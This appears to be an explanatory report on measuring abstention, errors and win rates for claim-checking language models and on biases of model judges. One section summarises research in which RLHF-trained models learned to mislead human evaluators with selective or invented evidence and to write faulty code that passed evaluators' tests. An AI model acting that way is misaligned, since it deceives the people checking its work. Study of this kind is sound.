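| System | Correct (of 300) | Definite verdicts, share right | Wrong definite verdicts | Beats Qwen 9B when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203, 75% | 50 | |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146, 81% | 28 | λ > 1.4 |
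| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159, 76% | 38 | λ > 2.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79, 72% | 22 | λ > 3.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five readings | 196 | 212, 77% | 49 | always |

The 27B model was right more often than the 9B model when it didn't abstain, though the difference could be due to chance. It made 22 fewer errors but also gave 30 fewer correct verdicts, so it is the better choice only if avoiding an error is worth more than 1.4 times as much as a correct verdict. That threshold is about nine times the break-even penalty in the worked example. Asking the 9B model five times and taking the most common verdict gave slightly more correct verdicts than asking it once, with no more errors. This avoided the trade-off but took about five times as many model calls.

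Nearly all of the lost verdicts were on supported claims, where the 27B model got 44 of 105 right and the 9B model got 72. One of these claims named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the incident and the prison sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B model and the dataset's annotators accepted it as sufficient evidence, but the 27B model didn't. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed it more closely. Some of the lost verdicts therefore reflect a stricter standard of proof, which some users would prefer. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model and say that one written for the larger model might close the gap.

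The 27B model's reluctance to give definite verdicts was more useful where evidence was missing. On the 45 claims without enough information, it was right on 38 and the 9B model on 33. When the relevant passages were left out, the 27B model gave a definite verdict on 21 of the 300 claims and the 9B model on 43. Assuming each model kept its accuracy on both kinds of claim, the 27B model would be more accurate overall only if more than about 55% of claims lacked enough information. The break-even share in the worked example is 7.7%, so an evaluator can't reuse the share from one comparison in another.

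### Training a model to answer selectively

A model can abstain from part of an answer. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the parts they are likely to get right and leave out the rest. The original model drafts an answer to each training question. Software splits the draft into fragments, such as single facts or steps of a calculation, and a larger model checks each fragment against a reference. The training target for a biography keeps only the correct facts. For a calculation, where each step depends on the last, it replaces everything from the first mistake onwards with "Unsure from here".

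The method has an adjustable level of caution. The developers sample five drafts per question, rank them by the share of correct fragments, and build the target from either a better draft or a worse one, which teaches the model to stop earlier.

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained one Llama3-70B model for biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding at the most cautious of three settings. Of the fragments it produced, 87% were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. Its completeness, the share of a full answer's fragments that it got right, averaged 25%, about half that of standard fine-tuning. If these averages described one typical answer needing 100 fragments, standard fine-tuning would give about 47 correct and 45 wrong, and the cautious model 25 correct and 4 wrong. The cautious model would then score higher if λ, the penalty for a wrong fragment relative to the credit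 for a correct one, exceeded about 0.5. That model suits a medical reference much better than a brainstorming tool, but readers of the reference would still miss three quarters of the answer.

Whether the method improves the trade-off between errors and abstentions, or only exchanges one for the other, depends on what counts as a complete answer. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* reports F1 scores that combine correctness and completeness. When completeness was measured against a full answer, Llama3-70B's F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.33 on biographies, hardly changed in mathematics (0.68 both times) and medicine (0.80 to 0.81), and fell in coding (0.44 to 0.41). When it was measured against only what the original model could produce, F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.68 on biographies and from 0.71 to 0.83 in coding. The second measure is a fair test of selectivity because it doesn't penalise a model for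 omitting what the original model could not produce, but the first is more relevant to a user who needs the whole answer.

The researchers also tried a version that keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them as uncertain, which left completeness close to that of standard training. Whether this works as a compromise depends on how often the doubtful answers are right. In the worked example, the fine-tuned model got only 29% of its withheld claims right when forced to choose between two verdicts, so showing those verdicts with a warning would mislead more readers than it helped.

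A language model acting as judge also compared answers from a moderately cautious version with those of the base model. Excluding ties, it preferred the cautious version in 50.8% of comparisons overall, 66.0% for biographies, and 41.8% to 45.4% in the other three subjects. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* suggests that judges may mark down abstentions where they value a complete answer. If so, the judge applied a penalty for abstaining that nobody had set and that may have varied by subject.

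## Breaking a pairwise win rate down by what changed

Developers often sum up a fine-tuned model with a single figure, its win rate against the original. A judge, either a person or another language model, compares two responses to the same prompt, one from each model, and decides which is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons the fine-tuned model wins, counting a tie as half a win, so 50% means the judge favours neither model.

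In the worked example, the fine-tuned model gives six fewer correct verdicts than the original. It could still appear modestly better in a pairwise comparison, for example if a judge compared the two models on the 300 answerable claims and the fine-tuned model won 167.5 comparisons, or 55.8%.

### How a comparison becomes a win

Model judges tend to favour whichever response appears in a particular position. A common remedy, described in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), is to ask the judge twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and keep the preference only if both answers agree. When they disagree, the paper's method picks a winner at random, but recording a tie instead gives the same win rate on average with less noise.

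Judges often change their preference when the order of the two items is swapped. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of models that judge relevance to a search query, these reversals turned about 24% to 45% of comparisons into ties. Ties, counted as half a win, pull a win rate towards 50%. If a judge prefers the fine-tuned model in 60% of decided comparisons but 40% of all comparisons are ties, the win rate is 56%.

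*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) uses a win-tie rate, which counts a tie with the reference response as a win. A judge that called every comparison a tie would produce a win-tie rate of 100%, so a rate above 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the model wins more often than it loses.

An evaluator could instead have the judge score each response separately and compare the scores, but this loses information. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tried both methods with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs and direct comparison on only 3.9%. With ties counted as half right, agreement with the reference preference was 60.5% for separate scores and 80.6% for direct comparison. Among pairs where the separate scores tied, direct comparison was right 94.1% of the time when the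 responses differed a lot in quality, but only 66.3% when they differed a little. Two versions of the same model often give similar responses, so a judge comparing them may do no better than the lower figure.

### Why the preferred response may be wrong

A judge usually has no reference verdict, and it has to compare the responses even when both are right or both are wrong. In the worked example, exactly one of the two verdicts is correct on only 34 of the 300 claims, and the two models gave the same verdict on most of the others. But on 43 claims, one model made an error and the other returned "insufficient evidence", and the win rate depends heavily on which of these the judge prefers.

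The table shows the win rate under three hypothetical judges. Each always prefers a correct verdict to any other outcome and chooses at random between outcomes it ranks equally.

| How the judge ranks the outcomes | Fine-tuned model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Correct first, wrong and "insufficient" equal | 49.0% |
| Correct, then "insufficient", then wrong | 55.2% |
| Correct, then wrong, then "insufficient" | 42.8% |

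The first judge compares verdicts only on correctness, so its win rate is always 50% plus half the change in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 2 points here, which gives a win rate of 49%. The second judge prefers an abstention to an error, like a user whose error penalty λ is above zero, and the third prefers an error to an abstention. All three rows use the same verdicts, yet the win rate varies by 12 points and could support either model, depending on the judge.

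### Counting the wins in each cell

To see where the 55.8% comes from, the evaluator can assign each comparison to its cell in the transition table. The judge has to compare the same saved responses that went into the table, because rerunning the models could change some verdicts. For each cell, the evaluator counts the fine-tuned model's wins and subtracts half the cell's comparisons, which is the count an even split would give.

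| Original → fine-tuned | Comparisons | Fine-tuned model's wins | Wins above an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct → correct | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Correct → wrong | 5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Correct → insufficient | 15 | 6 | −1.5 |
| Wrong → correct | 8 | 7 | +3 |
| Wrong → wrong | 42 | 21 | 0 |
| Wrong → insufficient | 40 | 36 | +16 |
| Insufficient → correct | 6 | 5 | +2 |
| Insufficient → wrong | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
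| Insufficient → insufficient | 21 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 167.5 | +17.5 |

Of the 17.5 wins above an even split, 16 come from the 40 claims on which a wrong verdict became "insufficient evidence". Without those claims, the fine-tuned model wins 131.5 of 260 comparisons, or 50.6%. Its newly correct verdicts add 5 wins, but its lost correct verdicts and new errors subtract 3.5.

Both models had the same outcome on 223 claims, and the fine-tuned model won exactly half of those comparisons. Since the verdicts match, a win rate other than half would have to come from the explanations, wording or length of the responses. For example, if the fine-tuned model had won 110 of the 160 comparisons between two correct verdicts, the evaluator would know that the judge preferred how it wrote. A win rate can also add the most to a transition table in these cells, because a clearer explanation of the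 same verdict may be a real improvement.

On the 34 claims with exactly one correct verdict, the judge chose that verdict 25 times (74%), so it recognises correctness better than chance but far from reliably. On 6 of 15 claims, it preferred "insufficient evidence" to a correct verdict.

Most of the cells are too small to interpret alone. The 95% range for 36 wins out of 40 is about 76% to 97%, so the judge clearly favoured the fine-tuned model there. But for 6 wins out of 15, the range is 16% to 68%, which is compatible with a strong preference for either model. The range for the overall win rate is about 50% to 61%.

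The 100 unanswerable claims need a separate breakdown because "insufficient evidence" is the correct verdict for them, so a win for replacing a wrong verdict with that label is a win for a correct answer.

### Testing whether tone explains the wins

The breakdown shows where the gain occurred but doesn't prove what caused it. When a wrong verdict became "insufficient evidence", the response's tone, length and explanation probably changed too. The judge may have chosen the new response because the original verdict was wrong, or because it tends to favour responses that discuss the limits of the evidence.

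The fine-tuned model won only 6 of the 15 comparisons in which a correct verdict became "insufficient evidence", which suggests that the judge did not favor every abstention. This evidence is weak, because the sample is small and these claims may be easier than the 40 that the original model got wrong.

A better test changes the tone of the responses and keeps the verdicts fixed. The evaluator writes a plain and a hedged version of both responses on each of the 40 claims. For the claim about bus fares used earlier, they might look like this:

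| Verdict | Plain version | Hedged version |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (wrong) | "Supported. The audit reports lower fares." | "This seems to be supported. The audit appears to report lower fares." |
| Insufficient evidence | "Insufficient evidence. The pages don't give the fares." | "I'm not sure these pages are enough. They don't seem to give the fares." |

The judge then compares the two verdicts in all four combinations of tone. If the fine-tuned model wins about 36 of 40 comparisons in every combination, tone isn't responsible. If it wins only about 20 when both responses are plain, the wins came mostly from tone. Intermediate results suggest that both tone and content matter.

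Researchers can make such versions in several ways. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) replaces individual words like "might" and "possibly" with words like "definitely" and "clear", and checks that the edits don't affect surface features such as length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed opening, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", to an otherwise identical answer. A language model can rewrite longer responses, but somebody should check that it kept the verdict and the facts.

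Length needs the same care because judges respond to it differently. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences and then use to score a language model's responses during its training. An older one favoured long correct answers over short ones, while several newer ones penalised the long ones.

If tone doesn't matter, the judge might still prefer "insufficient evidence" to any definite verdict, right or wrong. To test this, the evaluator can write a correct verdict for each of the 40 claims in the same plain tone and have the judge compare it with the abstention. If the judge prefers the correct verdict to the abstention, and the abstention to the wrong verdict, it is responding to correctness.

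### Whether judges reward correct answers

Researchers disagree about how closely judges' preferences follow correctness. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues argue in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) that model judges mainly reward style. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge compares a model's responses to 500 questions with those of a fixed baseline model. They asked four judges to rate five qualities separately and give an overall preference. Across the models tested, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

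They then altered the responses of the top-scoring model and had a judge compare them with the baseline again.

| Change to every response | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The software that changed the wording had instructions to keep every factual claim. Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 tests with known answers, and report that judges' preferences don't correlate with its measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following.

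Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They took five benchmarks with known answers, removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and had a model judge compare pairs of free-text answers without seeing the correct one. On each benchmark, they ranked between 10 and 27 models by the results of these comparisons. On four of the five, this ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with a ranking by accuracy, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, where the judge answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order.

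In almost 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. Model rankings based on those comparisons alone still followed accuracy, though less closely. They traced part of the reason to "echo", a fault in which a model finishes its answer and then repeats itself. Less accurate models did this more often. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding echo to one of them lowered the judge's probability of choosing it from 0.65 to 0.29. When only one answer was correct, echo made no significant difference.

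Differences in study design explain much of the disagreement. Arena-Hard-Auto uses open-ended questions, where one false fact may be a small part of a long response. GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, also judged the altered responses. Remeli and Hardt used questions with a single right answer, as in claim checking, so their results are probably a better guide to how a judge compares a correct verdict with a wrong one.

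But their results don't validate the 55.8% in the worked example. They ranked many different models and removed any whose accuracy was within 1 percentage point of another's, whereas the example compares two versions of one model that are 2 points apart. They also removed SimpleQA comparisons in which a model hadn't attempted an answer, because some models declined 36% to 62% of the questions. Their SimpleQA results therefore don't show how a judge ranks an abstention against an error, and nearly all the extra wins in the example come from such pairs.

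Echo also shows how a win rate could rise without better judgement. If fine-tuning on short verdicts teaches a model to stop cleanly after its answer, a judge may prefer that model's output even when both models give the same verdict. The fine-tuned model would then win more than half of the comparisons in the cells where the verdict didn't change.

People can also come to approve of a model more even though it isn't right more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students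 had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The evaluators didn't know whether a response came from before or after training.

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded for general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, rewarded for convincing evaluators on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

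The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The general preferences came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

Wen and colleagues also looked separately at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the general reward, evaluators' approval of those wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. These figures aren't win rates, because the evaluators approved or rejected one response at a time. In the breakdown by cell, the same effect would appear as extra wins where both verdicts are wrong. The fine-tuned model in the worked example won half of those comparisons (21 of 42), so there is no sign of the effect there. Both models in Wen and colleagues' study had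 about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

### How judges treat hedged answers

Model judges are usually less likely to choose a response that hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on 823 pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the content, and averaged the results over both orders of the responses. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct response.

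| Judge | Neither hedged | Only the correct one hedged | Only the wrong one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

Stronger judges were less affected. Confident phrases such as "very confidently" also hurt a response compared with plain wording, but less than hedging did. When the judges instead marked single answers against a reference answer, hedging lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct answers written by GPT-4 from 92.7% to 73.7%, while GPT-4-turbo became slightly more accurate. A judge that resists the effect of hedging in one task may therefore not resist it in another.

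The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 58.6% to 22.8% after the researchers hedged GPT-4o's responses. That drop of 36 points is more than twice the same judge's loss of accuracy in the table, probably because these comparisons included pairs in which both responses were right or both were wrong, so the judge had little to compare except wording.

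Reward models show the same bias in more recent tests. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one, because the hedge gives the reader some warning. All five models they tested significantly preferred the direct wrong answer. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Leng and colleagues in which reward models scored an otherwise identical response higher if it stated a higher numerical confidence.

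If fine-tuning makes a model hedge more, this bias lowers its win rate. The fine-tuned model would then win fewer than half of the comparisons in which both models give the same verdict, and it might do better if both responses were rewritten in plain wording.

The effect of hedging on human judges depends on their task. Hedging made almost no difference when they had a reference answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, human markers correctly judged 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones, although each figure is based on only 100 answers.

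People without a reference answer may use hedges as a clue to whether a response is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added hedges to exactly the turns an AI system got wrong. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When hedges were placed according to the system's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 fell on correct turns, and people distinguished right from wrong about as well as they had without hedges. A hedge can help a human judge reject errors, but only if the model hedges mainly when it is wrong.

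### How judges treat abstentions and refusals

People give abstentions low ratings when they are rating their own satisfaction. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people in the United States to rate 18 answers each to general questions on topics such as health and law. About half of the definite answers were wrong, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate. On a five-point scale, correct answers scored about 0.75 points above wrong ones, and definite answers scored about 1.9 points above refusals.

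A judge with that order of preference would be the third judge in the earlier table, which would give the fine-tuned model a win rate of 42.8%. The model's actual win rate of 55.8% is close to what the second judge would give. Whether the fine-tuned model beats the original could therefore depend on the judge.

The participants didn't know which answers were wrong, and nothing depended on their ratings. An editor who has to correct a published error might rank the outcomes differently. The basic refusal, "I'm unable to answer that question," was also unusually bare. When refusals were rare, adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When 4 of the 18 answers were refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 wasn't significant. The fine-tuned model in the worked example abstains on a quarter of the answerable claims, slightly more than 4 in 18.

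Nahar and colleagues found that abstaining did not increase people's trust in a model's other answers. Participants rated definite answers as equally accurate whether or not the system sometimes refused. A pairwise judge is even less likely to reward abstaining in this way, because it normally receives one claim at a time, and a single claim doesn't show that the fine-tuned model is right more often when it gives a definite verdict.

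Refusals on policy grounds also lose comparisons. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites Pasch's study of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of safety refusals, found that users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance.

Kireyev's own study measured how often users sent another message after a refusal. The same model sometimes refuses a risky request and sometimes answers an almost identical one, so Kireyev compared the two cases. Among 13 combinations of model and data source with enough data, a refusal significantly lowered the rate in seven, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Sending another message is an imperfect sign of satisfaction, since a user may leave with a complete answer or stay to retry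 a refused request.

None of these results shows how people judge a reasoned "insufficient evidence" verdict on a claim. Unlike a policy refusal, a correct "insufficient evidence" verdict gives the user information about the evidence. The evaluator should therefore keep policy refusals in a separate row and column of the breakdown, so their losses don't count against abstentions.

Evidence on how model judges treat abstention is also mixed, since the judge's preference in the study by Franzmeyer and colleagues varied by subject. A judge may undervalue a justified abstention if it overcommits, as Xu found in claim checkers.

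An evaluator can tell the judge how to rank the outcomes, for example that "insufficient evidence" is better than a wrong verdict but worse than a correct one. This makes the basis of the win rate explicit, but the judge may not follow the instruction. Feuer and colleagues found that judges gave some of their stated criteria far more weight than others without being told to. The evaluator can check the cells to see whether the judge followed the ranking. If it did, it should prefer the fine-tuned model in nearly all comparisons where an error became an abstention, and the original model in nearly all comparisons where a correct verdict became an abstention. In the worked example, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model in 36 of the 40 comparisons of the first kind, but preferred the original in only 9 of the 15 of the second kind.

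## Reporting the shift beside the win rate

The worked example's win rate of 55.8% would look like evidence of better verdicts if the evaluator published it alone. Readers need the verdict counts beside it to see that most of the extra wins came from errors turning into "insufficient evidence".

### A compact results table

The table below contains the minimum. Ranges are 95% ranges, and every row except the last covers the 300 answerable claims.

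| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the original | | 55.8% (50% to 61%) | |
| Win rate without the 40 claims that went from wrong to "insufficient" | | 50.6% | |
| Correct | 180 (60.0%) | 174 (58.0%) | −2.0 points (−5.8 to +1.8) |
| Wrong | 90 (30.0%) | 50 (16.7%) | −13.3 points (−18 to −9) |
| "Insufficient evidence" | 30 (10.0%) | 76 (25.3%) | +15.3 points (+10 to +20) |
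| Accuracy when committed, with coverage | 66.7% at 90.0% | 77.7% at 74.7% | +11.0 points (+6 to +16) |
| Claims the original got right | 180 | 160 correct, 5 wrong, 15 insufficient | |
| Claims the original got wrong | 90 | 8 correct, 42 wrong, 40 insufficient | |
| Claims the original left open | 30 | 6 correct, 3 wrong, 21 insufficient | |
| Recall of "supported" and of "refuted" | 60% each | 58% each | −2 points |
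| Recall of "insufficient evidence" (100 unanswerable claims) | 40% | 64% | +24 points (+11 to +37) |

The recall figures for "supported" and "refuted" are calculated as if the correct verdicts split evenly between the two labels. The range in the last row is calculated as if the two models' answers were independent, which probably makes it a little too wide. A note under the table should give the judge's name, the rule for counting ties and the number of verdicts that changed when the original model ran twice. If the evaluator trained with several seeds, each run needs its own column.

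The other measures can go in an appendix.

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.03 | 1.02 | about 0 (±0.4) |
| Threshold, c | 0.77 | 0.15 | −0.6 (±0.2) |
| Correct at 74.7% coverage | 173 (with a confidence cut-off) | 174 | +1 |
| Right when forced to choose | 196 (65.3%) | 196 (65.3%) | 0 (about ±4 points) |
| Withheld claims right when forced | 16 of 30 | 22 of 76 | |
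| Precision of "insufficient evidence" | 57% | 46% | −11 points |

A row should move to the main table if a claim in the text depends on it. For example, an evaluator who writes that the model's judgement improved should report d' and the equal-coverage comparison there.

Accuracy when committed and coverage share a row because neither means much without the other. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) likewise doesn't treat low coverage as a failure without also reporting the risk of error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document of test results published with the model, does something similar with answer length. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, so OpenAI reports the length-adjusted score, the unadjusted score and the average length together. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra before adjustment (58.4 to 56.9) but lower after it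 (56.5 to 58.3), because its answers were about 30% longer.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Pattern | Evidence needed | Permitted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| More correct answers | The whole range for the change in correct verdicts is above zero | "The fine-tuned model judged more claims correctly." |
| Fewer errors at equal sensitivity | Errors fell, the whole range for the change in d' is within a margin set in advance, and the original with a cut-off does as well at equal coverage | "The fine-tuned model makes fewer errors because it withholds more verdicts, and it tells claims apart about as well as before." |
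| Withheld answers that the model still has | Forced answers on the withheld claims are right clearly more often than guesses or a constant answer would be | "The fine-tuned model withholds some verdicts that it can get right when it has to choose." |
| Higher win rate with no measured gain in correctness | The range for the win rate is above 50%, but the range for the change in correct verdicts includes zero | "The judge preferred the fine-tuned model's responses, but the test found no gain in correct verdicts." |
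| Inconclusive | The range for the change in correct verdicts includes zero and extends beyond the acceptable loss | "The test can't rule out a loss of more than 3 points." |

In the worked example, the evaluator can use the sentence about the win rate, if it specifies answerable claims, and the one about an inconclusive result. The example comes close to showing fewer errors at equal sensitivity, but d' is uncertain by up to 0.4, so the evaluator should write "no measured change in sensitivity" instead of claiming that sensitivity stayed the same. The sentence about withheld answers would be wrong because only 22 of the 76 forced answers were right.

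The contract-reading model that Nayakanti and colleagues trained meets the condition for "more correct answers". They used a single seed, so the claim should cover only that model, not the training method in general.

A report should always state the denominator for "accuracy". It's best not to call a merely wrong verdict a "hallucination", because that implies the model made something up. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that exact-match software can even mark a valid answer wrong because it's missing from the list of accepted answers.

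Here is a summary of the worked example that claims too much:

> Fine-tuning raised our claim checker's accuracy from 67% to 78% and cut hallucinations by 44%. The new model detects missing evidence and beats the original in direct comparisons.

The figures are correct, but the first sentence leaves out the drop in coverage and the six lost correct verdicts. "Recognises missing evidence" implies better discrimination, which the test didn't find, and 76 of the model's 140 "insufficient evidence" verdicts were on claims that the evidence settles. A corrected version is longer:

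On 300 claims that the evidence settles, the fine-tuned model gave 50 wrong verdicts, down from 90. Its correct verdicts fell from 180 to 174, which could be due to chance. It returned "insufficient evidence" on 76 of these claims, up from 30. On 100 claims that the evidence leaves open, it correctly returned that verdict 64 times, up from 40. Its ability to tell the two kinds of claim apart did not measurably change. On the claims that the evidence settles, the original model with a confidence cut-off did about as well. A judge preferred the fine-tuned model's responses in 55.8% of comparisons (95% range 50% to 61%), and nearly all the wins above an even split came from claims where "insufficient evidence" replaced a wrong verdict.

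If there is room for only one sentence, "The fine-tuned model makes fewer errors, mostly because it withholds more verdicts" is accurate.

### Decisions to fix in advance

Several choices can change the conclusion, so the evaluator should write them down before running either model. The newsroom from the earlier examples might choose these rules:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Categories | Hedged verdicts count as committed. Premise denials and policy refusals each get a separate row. |
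| Main measure | The change in correct verdicts on answerable claims, with the mid-p version of McNemar's test |
| Error cost | £20, the same as a correct verdict saves, so λ = 1 |
| Margins | A loss of up to 3 points in accuracy is acceptable, and a change of up to 0.2 in d' counts as no change |
| Unreadable outputs | They count as not correct and get a separate row. If they exceed 2% for either model, both models run again with a higher length limit. |
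| Sorter | The model, its prompt and the sample that people will check |

Under these rules, the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original on the answerable claims, but the newsroom can't show that the loss of accuracy is within the 3-point margin. If it hadn't set that margin beforehand, it could have chosen 6 points afterwards and reported a pass.

The choice of grader can change a study's conclusions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models given explicit scoring rules, used a language model to grade replies. When it repeated the analysis with a simple rule-based grader, the decisions on two of its main hypotheses changed. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the language model agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time and the rule-based grader 83.8%. That was a good reason to prefer the language model, but an evaluator who chose a grader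 after seeing both sets of results could have picked the one that gave the conclusion they wanted.

A report needs to state its rule for unreadable outputs because there is no standard one. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) puts empty answers in the same category as "I don't know". Cheng and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as wrong when they tested their mathematics model, and training removed nearly all of the unreadable verdicts. If their software had converted those verdicts to empty answers and they had used the other paper's rule, training would have appeared to almost eliminate abstention.

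A dated file in a public repository is enough to show that the rules came first. If a rule proves unworkable, the evaluator can change it, as long as they report the change and the results under both versions. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of its card, where it noted, for example, that it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22 after finding a mistake in the test's configuration.

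### What to release

Readers can't recompute the comparison from totals alone. If correct verdicts fell from 180 to 174, the fine-tuned model could have lost 6 correct verdicts and gained none, or lost 126 and gained 120. McNemar's simple formula gives a p-value of 0.014 in the first case and 0.70 in the second.

The evaluator should therefore release both models' verdicts on every item. In these invented rows, the third claim is a copy of the second with the decisive evidence removed, so the two claims belong to the same family.

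| Claim | Family | Correct verdict | Original | Fine-tuned | Original, forced | Fine-tuned, forced | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 041 | 12 | Refuted | Supported | Insufficient | Supported | Supported | Fine-tuned |
| 042 | 13 | Supported | Supported | Insufficient | Supported | Supported | Original |
| 342 | 13 | Insufficient | Supported | Insufficient | | | Fine-tuned |

Readers can recompute nearly everything in the two results tables from a file with 400 such rows. The equal-coverage comparison also needs the original model's confidence in each verdict. Including the full replies lets others check the sorter, and including the judge's answers in both orders lets them check the ties. If the claims are confidential, or the evaluator wants to keep them out of future training data, the file can leave out the text and keep the numbers and verdicts.

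Benchmark publishers release questions more often than item-level verdicts. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, published 600 questions, a tenth of its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Developers can test their own models on these questions, but they would also need the item-level verdicts to see how two models' published scores came to differ.

### Current practice in system cards and benchmarks

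Some developers already separate errors from abstentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that the model answers without being given any documents. Each answer counts as "either correct, incorrect, or an abstention". The headline score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, equivalent to λ = 1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

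That explanation is useful because the net score doesn't show the shift. A score of 0.57 could mean 57% correct and none wrong, or 78.5% correct and 21.5% wrong. The card charts the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions, but it doesn't count how many questions moved from one group to another or compare the models when they answer the same share of questions. Readers therefore can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 is more accurate than Mythos 5 or only attempts more questions.

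The three categories also don't record how confidently an answer is stated. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Such an answer would get the same three-way grade as a hedged one.

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, measuring whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. It finds substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither measure has a category for responses that decline to answer, so a model could improve on both by answering less. The description of the test doesn't show whether this happened.

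Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, a net score and a hallucination rate for AA-Omniscience. Separate figures matter because they can move in different directions. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

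"Hallucination rate" has no agreed definition. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports wrong responses as a share of all responses. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by wrong answers plus abstentions, as does *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in medical assistants. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a hallucination as an answer to a question on which the model should have abstained. The worked example gives a different result under each definition.

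| Definition of hallucination rate | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts / all answerable claims | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Wrong verdicts / (wrong verdicts + abstentions), answerable claims | 75.0% | 39.7% |
| Definite verdicts on unanswerable claims / all unanswerable claims | 60.0% | 36.0% |

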